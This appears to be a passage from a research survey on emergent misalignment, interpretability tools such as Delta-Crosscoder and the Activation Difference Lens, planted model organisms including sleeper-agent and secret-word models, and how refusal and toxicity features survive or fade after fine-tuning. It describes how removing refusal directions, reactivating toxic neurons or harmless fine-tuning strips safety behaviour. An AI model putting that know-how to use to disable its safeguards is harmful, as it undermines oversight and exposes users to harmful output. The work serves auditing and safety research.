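*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by eroding safety alignment, which would make the change a loss rather than mainly the strengthening of an inherited villainous persona. On the simplest version of this view, fine-tuning should not make a model more misaligned if it never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o whose training had left out refusals. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults, and after fine-tuning on bad advice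 it became about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o did. So the loss of refusal training cannot be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since under reinforcement learning the models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than those with it. The weakening of the assistant persona is also a kind of loss, though that persona predates safety training.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (ICML 2026), Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning causes a different sort of loss, damaging the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered a 30-item morality questionnaire ten times as each character, rating every item from 0 to 5.

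After training on insecure code, the characters' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters' consistency, which Costa and Vicente measure as the inverse of the average spread among repeated answers, fell by 75% on average with insecure code. It also fell by 60% with secure code, so most of this drop comes from fine-tuning in general.

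They then looked for the collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio of the resulting activations,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. If four directions have equal variance, PR is 4. If their variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 100/52, or about 1.9. A lower ratio means that the characters differ from one another in fewer ways. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the gap between the two fine-tunes was only half a point, and each came from a single training run.

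This measure can detect a change that a ranking of latents would miss, because the characters could become less distinct while the average activation of each latent stayed the same. However, moving every character the same distance towards villainy leaves the participation ratio unchanged. The two methods measure different things, so neither result refutes the other, and Costa and Vicente accept that amplification and collapse can occur together.

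Costa and Vicente argue that choosing a dark character can't explain all of their results. The original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters. Most of the insecure-code models, asked for their own views, rated nearly everything high, including care and fairness. This is evidence against the insecure-code models having adopted the particular villains the researchers tested, but a sarcastic or inconsistent character might answer differently. Collapse also isn't necessary for misaligned answers, even if it usually accompanies them after fine-tuning, because steering an undamaged GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent is enough to make it misaligned.

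Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could help distinguish whether the misalignment comes from amplifying an inherited persona or from damage to the model's other characters. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for a wide range of characters. If the assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed distinct, amplification of an inherited persona would be enough to explain the misalignment. If protecting the characters also protected the assistant, damage to the characters would seem more likely to be a cause.

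## Small open models given one narrow new behaviour

OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary had no latents for features that the misaligned training might have added. A crosscoder trained on the parent and the fine-tuned model together can learn latents for such features. Researchers have tested crosscoders and simpler tools on small open models given one narrow new behaviour, because anyone can download such a model and its parent and repeat the comparison.

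These model organisms come in a few standard kinds. Some learned false facts from invented documents. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the best known of these, Cake Bake, which learned to recommend frozen butter, olive oil with vinegar, and an oven at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Others became emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word without saying it. One Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, through subliminal learning.

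### Why an ordinary crosscoder misses a small change

A BatchTopK crosscoder can keep only a limited number of latents active, and training favours those that reduce reconstruction error most. Suppose that, on one token, a feature common to both models has strength 5 in each, and a feature found only in the fine-tune has strength 2. Representing the common feature removes 5² + 5² = 50 units of squared error, and representing the new one removes 2² = 4. Any common feature with a strength above about 1.4 in each model would be favoured over the new one.

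The problem is worse when a feature is rarely active. A feature for baking temperatures is inactive on almost all text, so a latent for it barely reduces the loss over the whole training set. *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) attributes the failure of ordinary crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning to this effect. The change that controls the behaviour may contribute almost nothing to the loss.

If we subtract the parent's activation from the fine-tune's, the common feature cancels out (5 − 5 = 0) and the new one leaves 2, so the new feature is now larger. Delta-Crosscoder, the tool the paper introduces, uses this difference as an extra training signal.

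It reserves a fifth of the dictionary for features that both models share, much like the designated shared latents tried on the sleeper agent. The remaining latents are meant for differences. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, so strong common features can't take every place. Training then adds a delta loss. If a is the parent's activation, b is the fine-tune's, and u and v are a latent's directions in the two models, it is

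‖(b − a) − Σ f (v − u)‖²,

where f is the latent's strength and the sum leaves out the shared latents. Masking them in this way stops them from absorbing the change that the other latents are supposed to represent.

In the example, leaving out the new feature adds 4 to the delta loss, and leaving out the common one adds nothing. But the delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights harmed the reconstruction, so the 4 adds only 0.02 to the total loss. With these numbers, the separate limits would have to account for most of the effect. The paper's ablation studies vary the training text and the dictionary size but don't remove these components one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

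The researchers also needed text on which the two models differ. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the parent answer half and the fine-tune answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If the fine-tune recommends reckless investments in ordinary conversation, its answers will contain text that reveals the change. Contrastive text would be much less useful for studying a sleeper agent whose trigger never occurs in the prompts.

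### Ten organisms out of ten

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tunes. Six were emergently misaligned (a Llama and a Qwen for each kind of bad advice), two were Llamas with false facts, one was a Gemma with the secret word "gold", and one was the cat-loving Qwen. For each fine-tune, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three by steering with them and reading the text that activated them most. They counted a method as successful on a fine-tune if it found at least one latent that controlled the planted behaviour.

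Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. For an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes in one section but reports four in another. With 400 active latents, it reports four successes.

Ten successes against six is a modest lead. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same method would win on all four organisms where their results differed. Judging by the paper's list of successes, all four were fine-tunes of Llama, so the older method may have had trouble with Llama in particular rather than with narrow fine-tuning in general.

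The paper reports a 40% "false-positive" rate for designated shared latents, but it uses the term for missed organisms, which are false negatives. A false positive would normally be a latent that the method selects although it is unrelated to the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder selected many of these, since in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect. This is a small inconvenience for an auditor, who can test three latents quickly, whereas OpenAI had to steer with 1,000 latents in the GPT-4o study.

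A tool designed to magnify small differences might also detect differences that don't exist. To check, the researchers trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of the chat model Llama 3.1 8B. In this paper, the relative decoder norm is the length of one model's direction divided by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 again means they are equal. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none controlled any behaviour. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy, since two identical models have no difference to fit. A fine-tune on varied, harmless text would have been a harder control, because its activations would differ from the parent's without any planted behaviour to find.

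The values for real fine-tunes are not far outside that range. The paper reports a value of 52.5, apparently a percentage, for the most extreme latent in a run without the fine-tuning data, and similar values for runs with it. At 0.525, the shorter of the latent's two directions is still about 90% as long as the longer one, so the cut-offs used for Gemma 2 2B would class the latent as shared. Delta-Crosscoder is therefore good at ranking latents for further tests, but a high rank doesn't mean that the parent lacked the feature.

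The number of latents found also depends on the dictionary's size. When the dictionary has about 114,000 latents instead of about 18,000, the one or two dominant latents split into about six, each linked to a different kind of harmful behaviour. Counting each latent as a separate gain would therefore produce a different history for each dictionary.

### What steering the parent can show

In each misaligned fine-tune, *Delta-Crosscoder* found one latent that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusal. To test whether a behaviour was already present in the parent, the paper steered the parent with the corresponding directions. Adding the misalignment direction made the parent give harmful answers that it otherwise didn't give. The paper concludes that the parent already had the capability, but that it was normally inactive.

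The cake-baking model shows why this conclusion doesn't follow from steering alone. When the researchers asked the parent whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, it correctly disagreed, but it agreed when they added the cake latent's direction. They got the same kind of result with a Llama that had learned that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. Other researchers had made up both claims for the fine-tuning documents, so the parent can hardly have held them as dormant beliefs.

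Steering can add information to a model as well as reveal what is already there. Suppose the parent gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of −1, and each unit of a steering direction raises "yes" by 1 and lowers "no" by 0.5. Adding three units brings "yes" to 2 and "no" to 0.5, so the parent now outputs "yes". This only requires the parent's later layers to respond to the direction, even if its earlier layers never produce it on any text.

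Researchers can also train such a direction directly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) cites a finding that, on several tasks, a fine-tune acts like one constant vector added to the activations, and that training a vector from scratch with the model's weights frozen can reproduce the new behaviour. If a vector can encode what a fine-tune learned, adding it to the parent model may simply transfer what was learned.

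These vectors may reproduce the trained behaviour but fail outside it. In one *Beyond Owls* experiment, a student model learned a counting task from its teacher. On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had not included, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and a trained steering vector's was 0.0%. A more informative test is therefore whether the steered parent does things that the fine-tuning data never taught.

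The misalignment latents give better evidence of an inherited capability than the cake latent does. Steering with the latent from the medical fine-tune often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful advice instead of bad medical advice. The fine-tuning data contained no financial advice, so the financial suggestions probably came from the parent model. They could also have come from the crosscoder's training text, which included real chatbot conversations, some of them about cryptocurrency or manipulative role-play. Even so, the steering result is better evidence of inheritance than the parent's misbehaviour alone.

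The cat-loving model is an intermediate case. On general prompts, its latent made the parent talk more about animals, including dogs and dolphins. When asked for its favourite animal, the parent expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. Evidently, the parent responded to a broad animal direction, and the specific preference for cats depended on something else that fine-tuning had changed.

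A stronger design is to take the direction from the parent model before training the fine-tune, as Nadaf did with the persona directions of a Qwen chat model. Adding these directions to the parent caused misalignment, while adding a random vector of the same length caused none at any strength. Nadaf had saved the directions before using any misaligned model, so they could not have contained anything learned from the fine-tuning data.

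All the parents in these experiments were chat models, although the papers often call them base models. Even convincing evidence that a capability was dormant in the parent would therefore not show whether it came from pre-training or chat training.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study of 33 organisms mentioned earlier, introduced a simpler tool that needs no dictionary, the Activation Difference Lens. The lens averages the difference in activations on ordinary text, separately at each of the first five tokens, and provides two ways to interpret each average.

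1. Translate the average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, in place of the next word to be repeated, and see which word the model writes.
2. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tune's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so averaging leaves the shift that the fine-tune produces on all text. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and the parent model. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cosy cat coffee.

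The 91% success rate reported earlier for an AI agent given these results used a lenient standard, counting any grade of at least 2 out of 5 as a success. For a false-facts model, identifying only the general topic was enough for a 2. The agent earned at least a 4 on 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the lens. On a small Gemma model trained on the cake facts, the agent with the lens recognised technical baking instruction but earned only a 3.

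*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its results with the lens's best published scores. Given only a few activating texts and steered answers, a language model inferred the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as with the lens for the misaligned and false-facts models. Both methods scored perfectly on the secret-word model, and the lens did better on the cat-loving one. The lens needs far less compute because it only takes averages, but it gives one combined shift per token position, so it can't separate a misalignment feature from a refusal feature, or a new feature from an amplified one.

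The lens also worked without the fine-tune's immediate parent. For five sets of false facts in each of two model families, the researchers compared the fine-tune with the original base model instead of the chat model it came from. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference now also included everything that chat training had changed. This is useful to an auditor who can obtain only the base model. It also suggests that these model organisms are unusual, since the effects of a short fine-tune on false facts about cakes stood out over those of all the chat training.

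### Why these organisms may be too easy

The researchers also tested their explanation that the traces come from overfitting. They replaced the component of the fine-tune's activation along the average difference with the parent's. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and the Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary text better. Gemma didn't improve on ordinary text, perhaps because its activations had changed too much overall. The traces are therefore partly a by-product of the training, separate from the false belief the researchers wanted to plant.

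Adding 4,000 samples of unrelated text to 40,000 training documents weakened the traces considerably. The traces disappeared in the smallest Llama, but that model also learned the false facts less well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore warns against treating such narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

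*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) complicates this advice. It re-examined 19 of the small models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained. Some of those trained on demonstrations mixed with chat data had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning had become easier to distinguish from the parent model's. A method that translates activations into words revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general abilities, as measured by a general knowledge exam (rank correlation 0.76). So narrow training can make a planted trait unrealistically easy to find, but general damage to the model can make it harder to find.

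These organisms are also a weak test of whether looking inside a model is worthwhile. *Diff Mining* compares only the two models' scores for possible next tokens, yet it identified the subjects of the same kinds of fine-tuning. For the cat-loving model, it found words such as "kitten" and "furry". Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score shows that it can recover a concentrated change, but finding a change that isn't apparent from the outputs is harder.

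### One direction in several misaligned fine-tunes

If separate fine-tunes of one parent model become misaligned through the same internal direction, they may be using something they all inherited from the parent. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated this in two 2025 papers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* compared their internal directions.

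According to Nadaf's summary, the misalignment directions of fine-tunes trained on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one fine-tune, removing its direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%. When the researchers removed the same direction from two fine-tunes with different training data and set-ups, misalignment fell by 90% in one and 78% in the other.

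The direction clearly has much the same effect in all three models. Soligo and colleagues suggest that it already mattered for alignment in the parent, but they inferred this from the transfer and did not test the parent. The parent wasn't broadly misaligned, so each fine-tuned model gained the behaviour separately. The direction could still be inherited, in which case this would resemble deep homology. Alternatively, each model might have formed a new direction, and the directions might be similar because the models had similar training and identical starting weights. Results from the owl-loving Qwen models show that separate gains from one parent can match at least this closely.

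Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that contribute to the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on each of the three kinds of bad advice. They then copied the outputs of 368 attention heads from a fine-tune into the parent, one head at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the parent's activation towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

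Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If all 368 heads were equally likely to rank that highly, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001 (368 × (5/368)³). This calculation makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because some heads probably have large effects after almost any fine-tuning. In a more informative experiment, Haseeb and Tahir restored the parent's outputs at each fine-tune's top five heads while the fine-tune wrote answers.

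| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | With the parent's outputs at the top five heads | With the parent's outputs at random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between fine-tunes and measured how much the outputs shifted each fine-tune's preference towards prewritten misaligned answers. On average, a sibling's outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the fine-tune's own. The fine-tunes had therefore changed these heads in partly interchangeable ways.

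All three models inherited those heads from the parent, but they inherited every other head too. The parent seems to have determined which heads training on bad advice would change. That fits an inherited mechanism and parallel construction about equally well. The evidence is also limited, because the final tests used only nine prompts and each dataset had only one training run, with the same random seed for all three runs.

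### When the direction does not transfer

The three advice datasets are all harmful, and they also share a format: a user asks for a recommendation and the assistant gives a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared them with insecure code and with other datasets in different formats.

| Parent | Fine-tunes compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
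| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The parents are chat models with about 32 billion parameters. The fine-tunes in each family share a parent, but that is not enough to give them a common direction. How similar their directions are depends heavily on the form of the training data.

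Removing directions gave an even clearer result. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in its sibling, which was trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%. If both models used the same inherited mechanism, and each direction measured it accurately, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

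These directions may not measure misalignment alone, though, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that theirs may also encode differences in content or style. Suppose that each direction combines one unit of misalignment with two units of format, and that different components are at right angles to one another. Two fine-tunes with the same misalignment component but different formats would have a cosine similarity of 0.2, while two with different misalignment components but the same format would have a similarity of 0.8. Cosine similarity alone therefore can't establish whether two fine-tunes share a mechanism. Still, format alone would not easily explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

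Nadaf's experiments avoid part of this problem because the reckless and careful speakers used identical words. Nadaf found four directions in the Qwen parent for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. So in this parent, code and advice had a common representation of the speaker's character before any fine-tuning. Nobody has tested in the same way whether Olmo has such a representation, or whether fine-tuning on insecure code uses it.

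Li and colleagues also measured how close each prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the parent's activations, before any misaligned training. Fine-tunes tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. For the parents' own answers, the correlation was only −0.07. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general evil persona, because parents told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The result also means that where a fine-tune's new behaviour spreads depends on representations the parent already had.

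An inherited mechanism is the better explanation for bad advice in Qwen, mainly because Nadaf first found the directions in the parent and then prevented misalignment by removing them during training. Whether the mechanism is also inherited for insecure code in Olmo is still an open question. A family tree should record the misaligned behaviour as a separate gain in each fine-tune. The direction behind it needs its own entry, marked as present in the parent only where somebody has tested the parent.

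We also don't know how much earlier in training the directions arose. Nadaf's directions overlap substantially with the direction for the model's assistant character (an average cosine of 0.565), so chat training may have created or sharpened them. Nadaf says the most valuable remaining measurement would be to repeat the search in the pretrained base model or in checkpoints from its chat training.

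## Whether refusal and toxicity features are deleted or only switched off

Base models learn toxic language from web pages, and developers use further training to suppress it. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning often weakens those refusals. When either behaviour disappears from a model's outputs, the feature behind it may have been deleted or may only be inactive. If it is only inactive, the behaviour may return, which would be undesirable for toxicity but desirable for refusal.

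### Refusal in base models

Much of the current work on refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

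Arditi and colleagues then asked whether chat training had created this direction. They ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions and compared each model's activations with the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model. The cosine similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the base model already has the feature and that chat training repurposes it. But they found the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, so it may represent harm rather than refusal, as they acknowledge.

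They had also assumed that base models don't refuse. Later that year, in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models and their chat versions 100 harmful requests, formatted as a dialogue, and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction could both produce and prevent refusals in the base model. This is good causal evidence that chat training amplified an inherited mechanism.

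The third pair, LLaMA 1 7B and its chat descendant Vicuna, gave a different result. Suppressing the base model's refusal direction didn't stop refusals in either model, although suppressing Vicuna's own direction did stop them in Vicuna. The base model refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising.

One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's pre-training text predates ChatGPT, while the text for the two newer models may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that Qwen's developers had added instruction data when pre-training the next Qwen generation and might have done so for this one. If so, part of what looks like inheritance from a base model is the effect of chat-style data used in pre-training.

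In reply, Kissane's team tested Pythia 12B, whose pre-training text is public. It refused 13% of the harmful requests, and it refused all of them when the prompt introduced it as a helpful and polite assistant, though it often just said it was unable to help. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, a base model's refusal is partly a prediction of how a particular character would answer.

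### From the base model to the chat model

Kissane and colleagues had mainly transferred directions from chat models to base models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer from base models to chat models. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests when the researchers removed or added refusal directions from different models.

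| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT, another fine-tune of the base model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, even though directions can transfer between the two models. A direction that separates true from false statements changed the chat model's judgements about equally well whichever model it came from.

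Results for other families were mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it reduced them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from removing the chat model's own direction. The Qwen result looks more like a partly inherited mechanism than a failed transfer, which is how Du and colleagues classify it. For Llama, they took the base and chat directions from different token positions, which may explain some of the mismatch.

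Du and colleagues describe Tulu as an intermediate stage between the base and chat models, but the Allen Institute for AI made it from the base model, separately from Meta's chat model. Tulu's refusal direction worked far better in the chat model than the base model's direction did. Tulu and the chat model therefore seem to have gained similar refusal mechanisms separately, perhaps because they built on the same inherited parts or because their training data were alike.

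For Gemma 2 9B, Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, and Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction mostly fails in the chat model. An invented example shows how both can be true. The first number in each activation represents harm in the request, and the second is a refusal signal that chat training added. On harmful requests, the base model's activation is (1, 0) and the chat model's is (1, 2). On harmless requests, both are (0, 0). This makes the refusal direction (1, 0) for the base model and (1, 2) for the chat model.

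Suppose the base model refuses when the first number is high, and the chat model when the second is. Adding (1, 2) to the base model raises its first number, so it refuses. Adding (1, 0) to the chat model leaves the second number at zero, so nothing happens. The base model's activation on harmful requests also has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the chat direction, which is the kind of match that Arditi and colleagues observed. In this example, the chat model inherited the harm feature and gained the refusal signal. (The example is too simple to explain why removing the chat direction also stopped refusals in Gemma's base model. Here it would lower the first number only from 1 to 0.8.)

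More recent work supports a similar division. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of base and chat models. Harmfulness can already be read from the base models' activations, while the chat models' feed-forward layers add a strong refusal signal at the start of the answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the refusal mechanism as built anew in post-training. Its closest precursor has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished version, about twice the chance level.

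Character reconstruction therefore needs at least two entries, one for the representation of harm and one for the link from harm to refusal. The representation comes from the base model. The link seems to be amplified in some families, such as Qwen 1.5, and mostly new in others, such as Llama 3.1.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

With toxicity, the base model has the unwanted feature and training is meant to remove it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what such training does inside GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred to the other. Its loss for each pair is

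L = −log σ(β log(p₊ / q₊) − β log(p₋ / q₋)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected continuations, q₊ and q₋ are the original model's probabilities, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred continuation more than the original did. Here the rejected continuations were toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

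Lee and colleagues then looked at the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a key k, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value v, which it adds to the model's activation. For input x, a layer's output is

Σ g(k · x) v,

where the sum runs over neurons and g is a function that nearly eliminates negative numbers. The values of some neurons promote swear words or insults.

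DPO left these keys and values almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between their versions before and after training. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the inputs so that they matched the toxic keys less well. For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and its input moves from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). Then k · x falls from 2 to 0.5, and the neuron contributes much less although its key and value are the same. When the researchers made seven toxic neurons more sensitive to their inputs, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. They concluded that training had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

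*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included Lee, later corrected part of this account. The team repeated the training on GPT-2 and three larger models, and set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of these neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed more. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, copying the activations of every neuron that pushed less reduced toxicity more than DPO did. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, it reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO.

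The correction changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but not the finding that the toxic neurons survive DPO. In all four models, the neurons' values before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Reactivating a few neurons can evidently restore a behaviour even if quieting them did little to suppress it. For an auditor worried about toxicity returning, the effect of reactivating those neurons therefore matters more than how much of DPO's effect they explain.

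### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless, widely used data can make it less safe, though harmful data reduces safety more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks on a Llama 3 chat model succeeded 75.4% of the time after training on only 100 harmless examples, while two other learned skills declined much less.

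A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests may no longer detect that they are harmful, or it may detect this and answer anyway. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models to find out which happens. The training data covered general instructions, code, maths problems and medical exam questions. In 84 of the fine-tunes, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

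For each parent, the researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at two positions. One was the last token of the request, and the other was the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. They then applied the parent's probes unchanged to its fine-tunes and measured

d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores.

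The table gives the median d′ in the fine-tunes as a share of the parent's.

| Fine-tunes | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, harm was as easy to detect as in the parent, even in a fine-tune that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. Together, these changes reduced d′ to about 0.41 of its original value, close to the median in the table.

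The drift was closely correlated with behaviour. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the remaining d′ before the answer and the rise in harmful answers was −0.87. The pattern also held for individual requests. One example is a question about robbing a bank, scored on a scale where the parent's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. Just before the answer, the question scored 1.02 in a Llama chat model, 0.52 in a fine-tune that answered it, and 1.01 in a sibling, trained on maths problems, that still refused.

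Some of this drift is unrelated to harm. A control probe for request length also became less accurate just before the answer, keeping 0.58 of its separation in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.72 in the others. When Cao and colleagues trained new harm probes on each fine-tune, the weakened models kept 0.67 of the parent's separation instead of 0.38, so part of the apparent loss was only a change in how the models represent the information. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports a similar change in three other models, whose refusal directions rotated throughout fine-tuning, most sharply near the start.

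These results suggest that harmless fine-tuning weakens the connection between detecting harm and refusing, but they don't prove it, because a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their probes were also less accurate on requests from new sources, where the weakened models kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

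### What would show that a feature is lost

To call a feature lost, researchers would need to find that it no longer activates where it used to, that no probe can recover its information, that steering with it has no effect, and that retraining doesn't quickly bring it back. Each of these findings can be misleading by itself.

An inactive feature is the weakest evidence that refusal has been deleted, because refusal has several components. Gemma's chat model, for instance, had separate latents for different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions for 11 categories of refusal differ, and that some components remain after one is removed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that gives a model several refusal directions at different stages of training. In each of three finished models, adding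 any one of four to six of these directions could still make the model refuse many harmless requests. The models would therefore not have lost refusal if one of these directions had become inactive.

A probe can also fail when the information is still there. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), fine-tuning on a few harmful examples made the parent's cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts unreliable, but the probe still largely ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Researchers should therefore adjust the cut-off and train a new probe before concluding that the information is gone. Successfully probing for harm is also weak evidence that a model has a refusal mechanism. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code model that rarely refuses anything. A probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but amplifying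 the refusal direction never made the model refuse before its output became incoherent, so it had apparently never gained much of a refusal mechanism.

Steering tests whether the later layers can still turn a signal into a refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds the refusal direction of a Llama 2 chat model to its medical fine-tune. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%, but the rate for another type of request rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The fine-tune had evidently kept some of the mechanism for refusing.

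Researchers can also remove the fine-tune's own refusal direction and measure the relative drop in refusals, as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) does along a chain of fine-tunes:

drop = 1 − (refusal rate after removal / refusal rate before).

If refusals fall from 80% to 20%, the relative drop is 0.75, so refusal still depends heavily on that direction. The measure is unreliable for a model that rarely refuses. With 100 prompts, a fall from four refusals to two gives a relative drop of 0.5 but could easily be chance.

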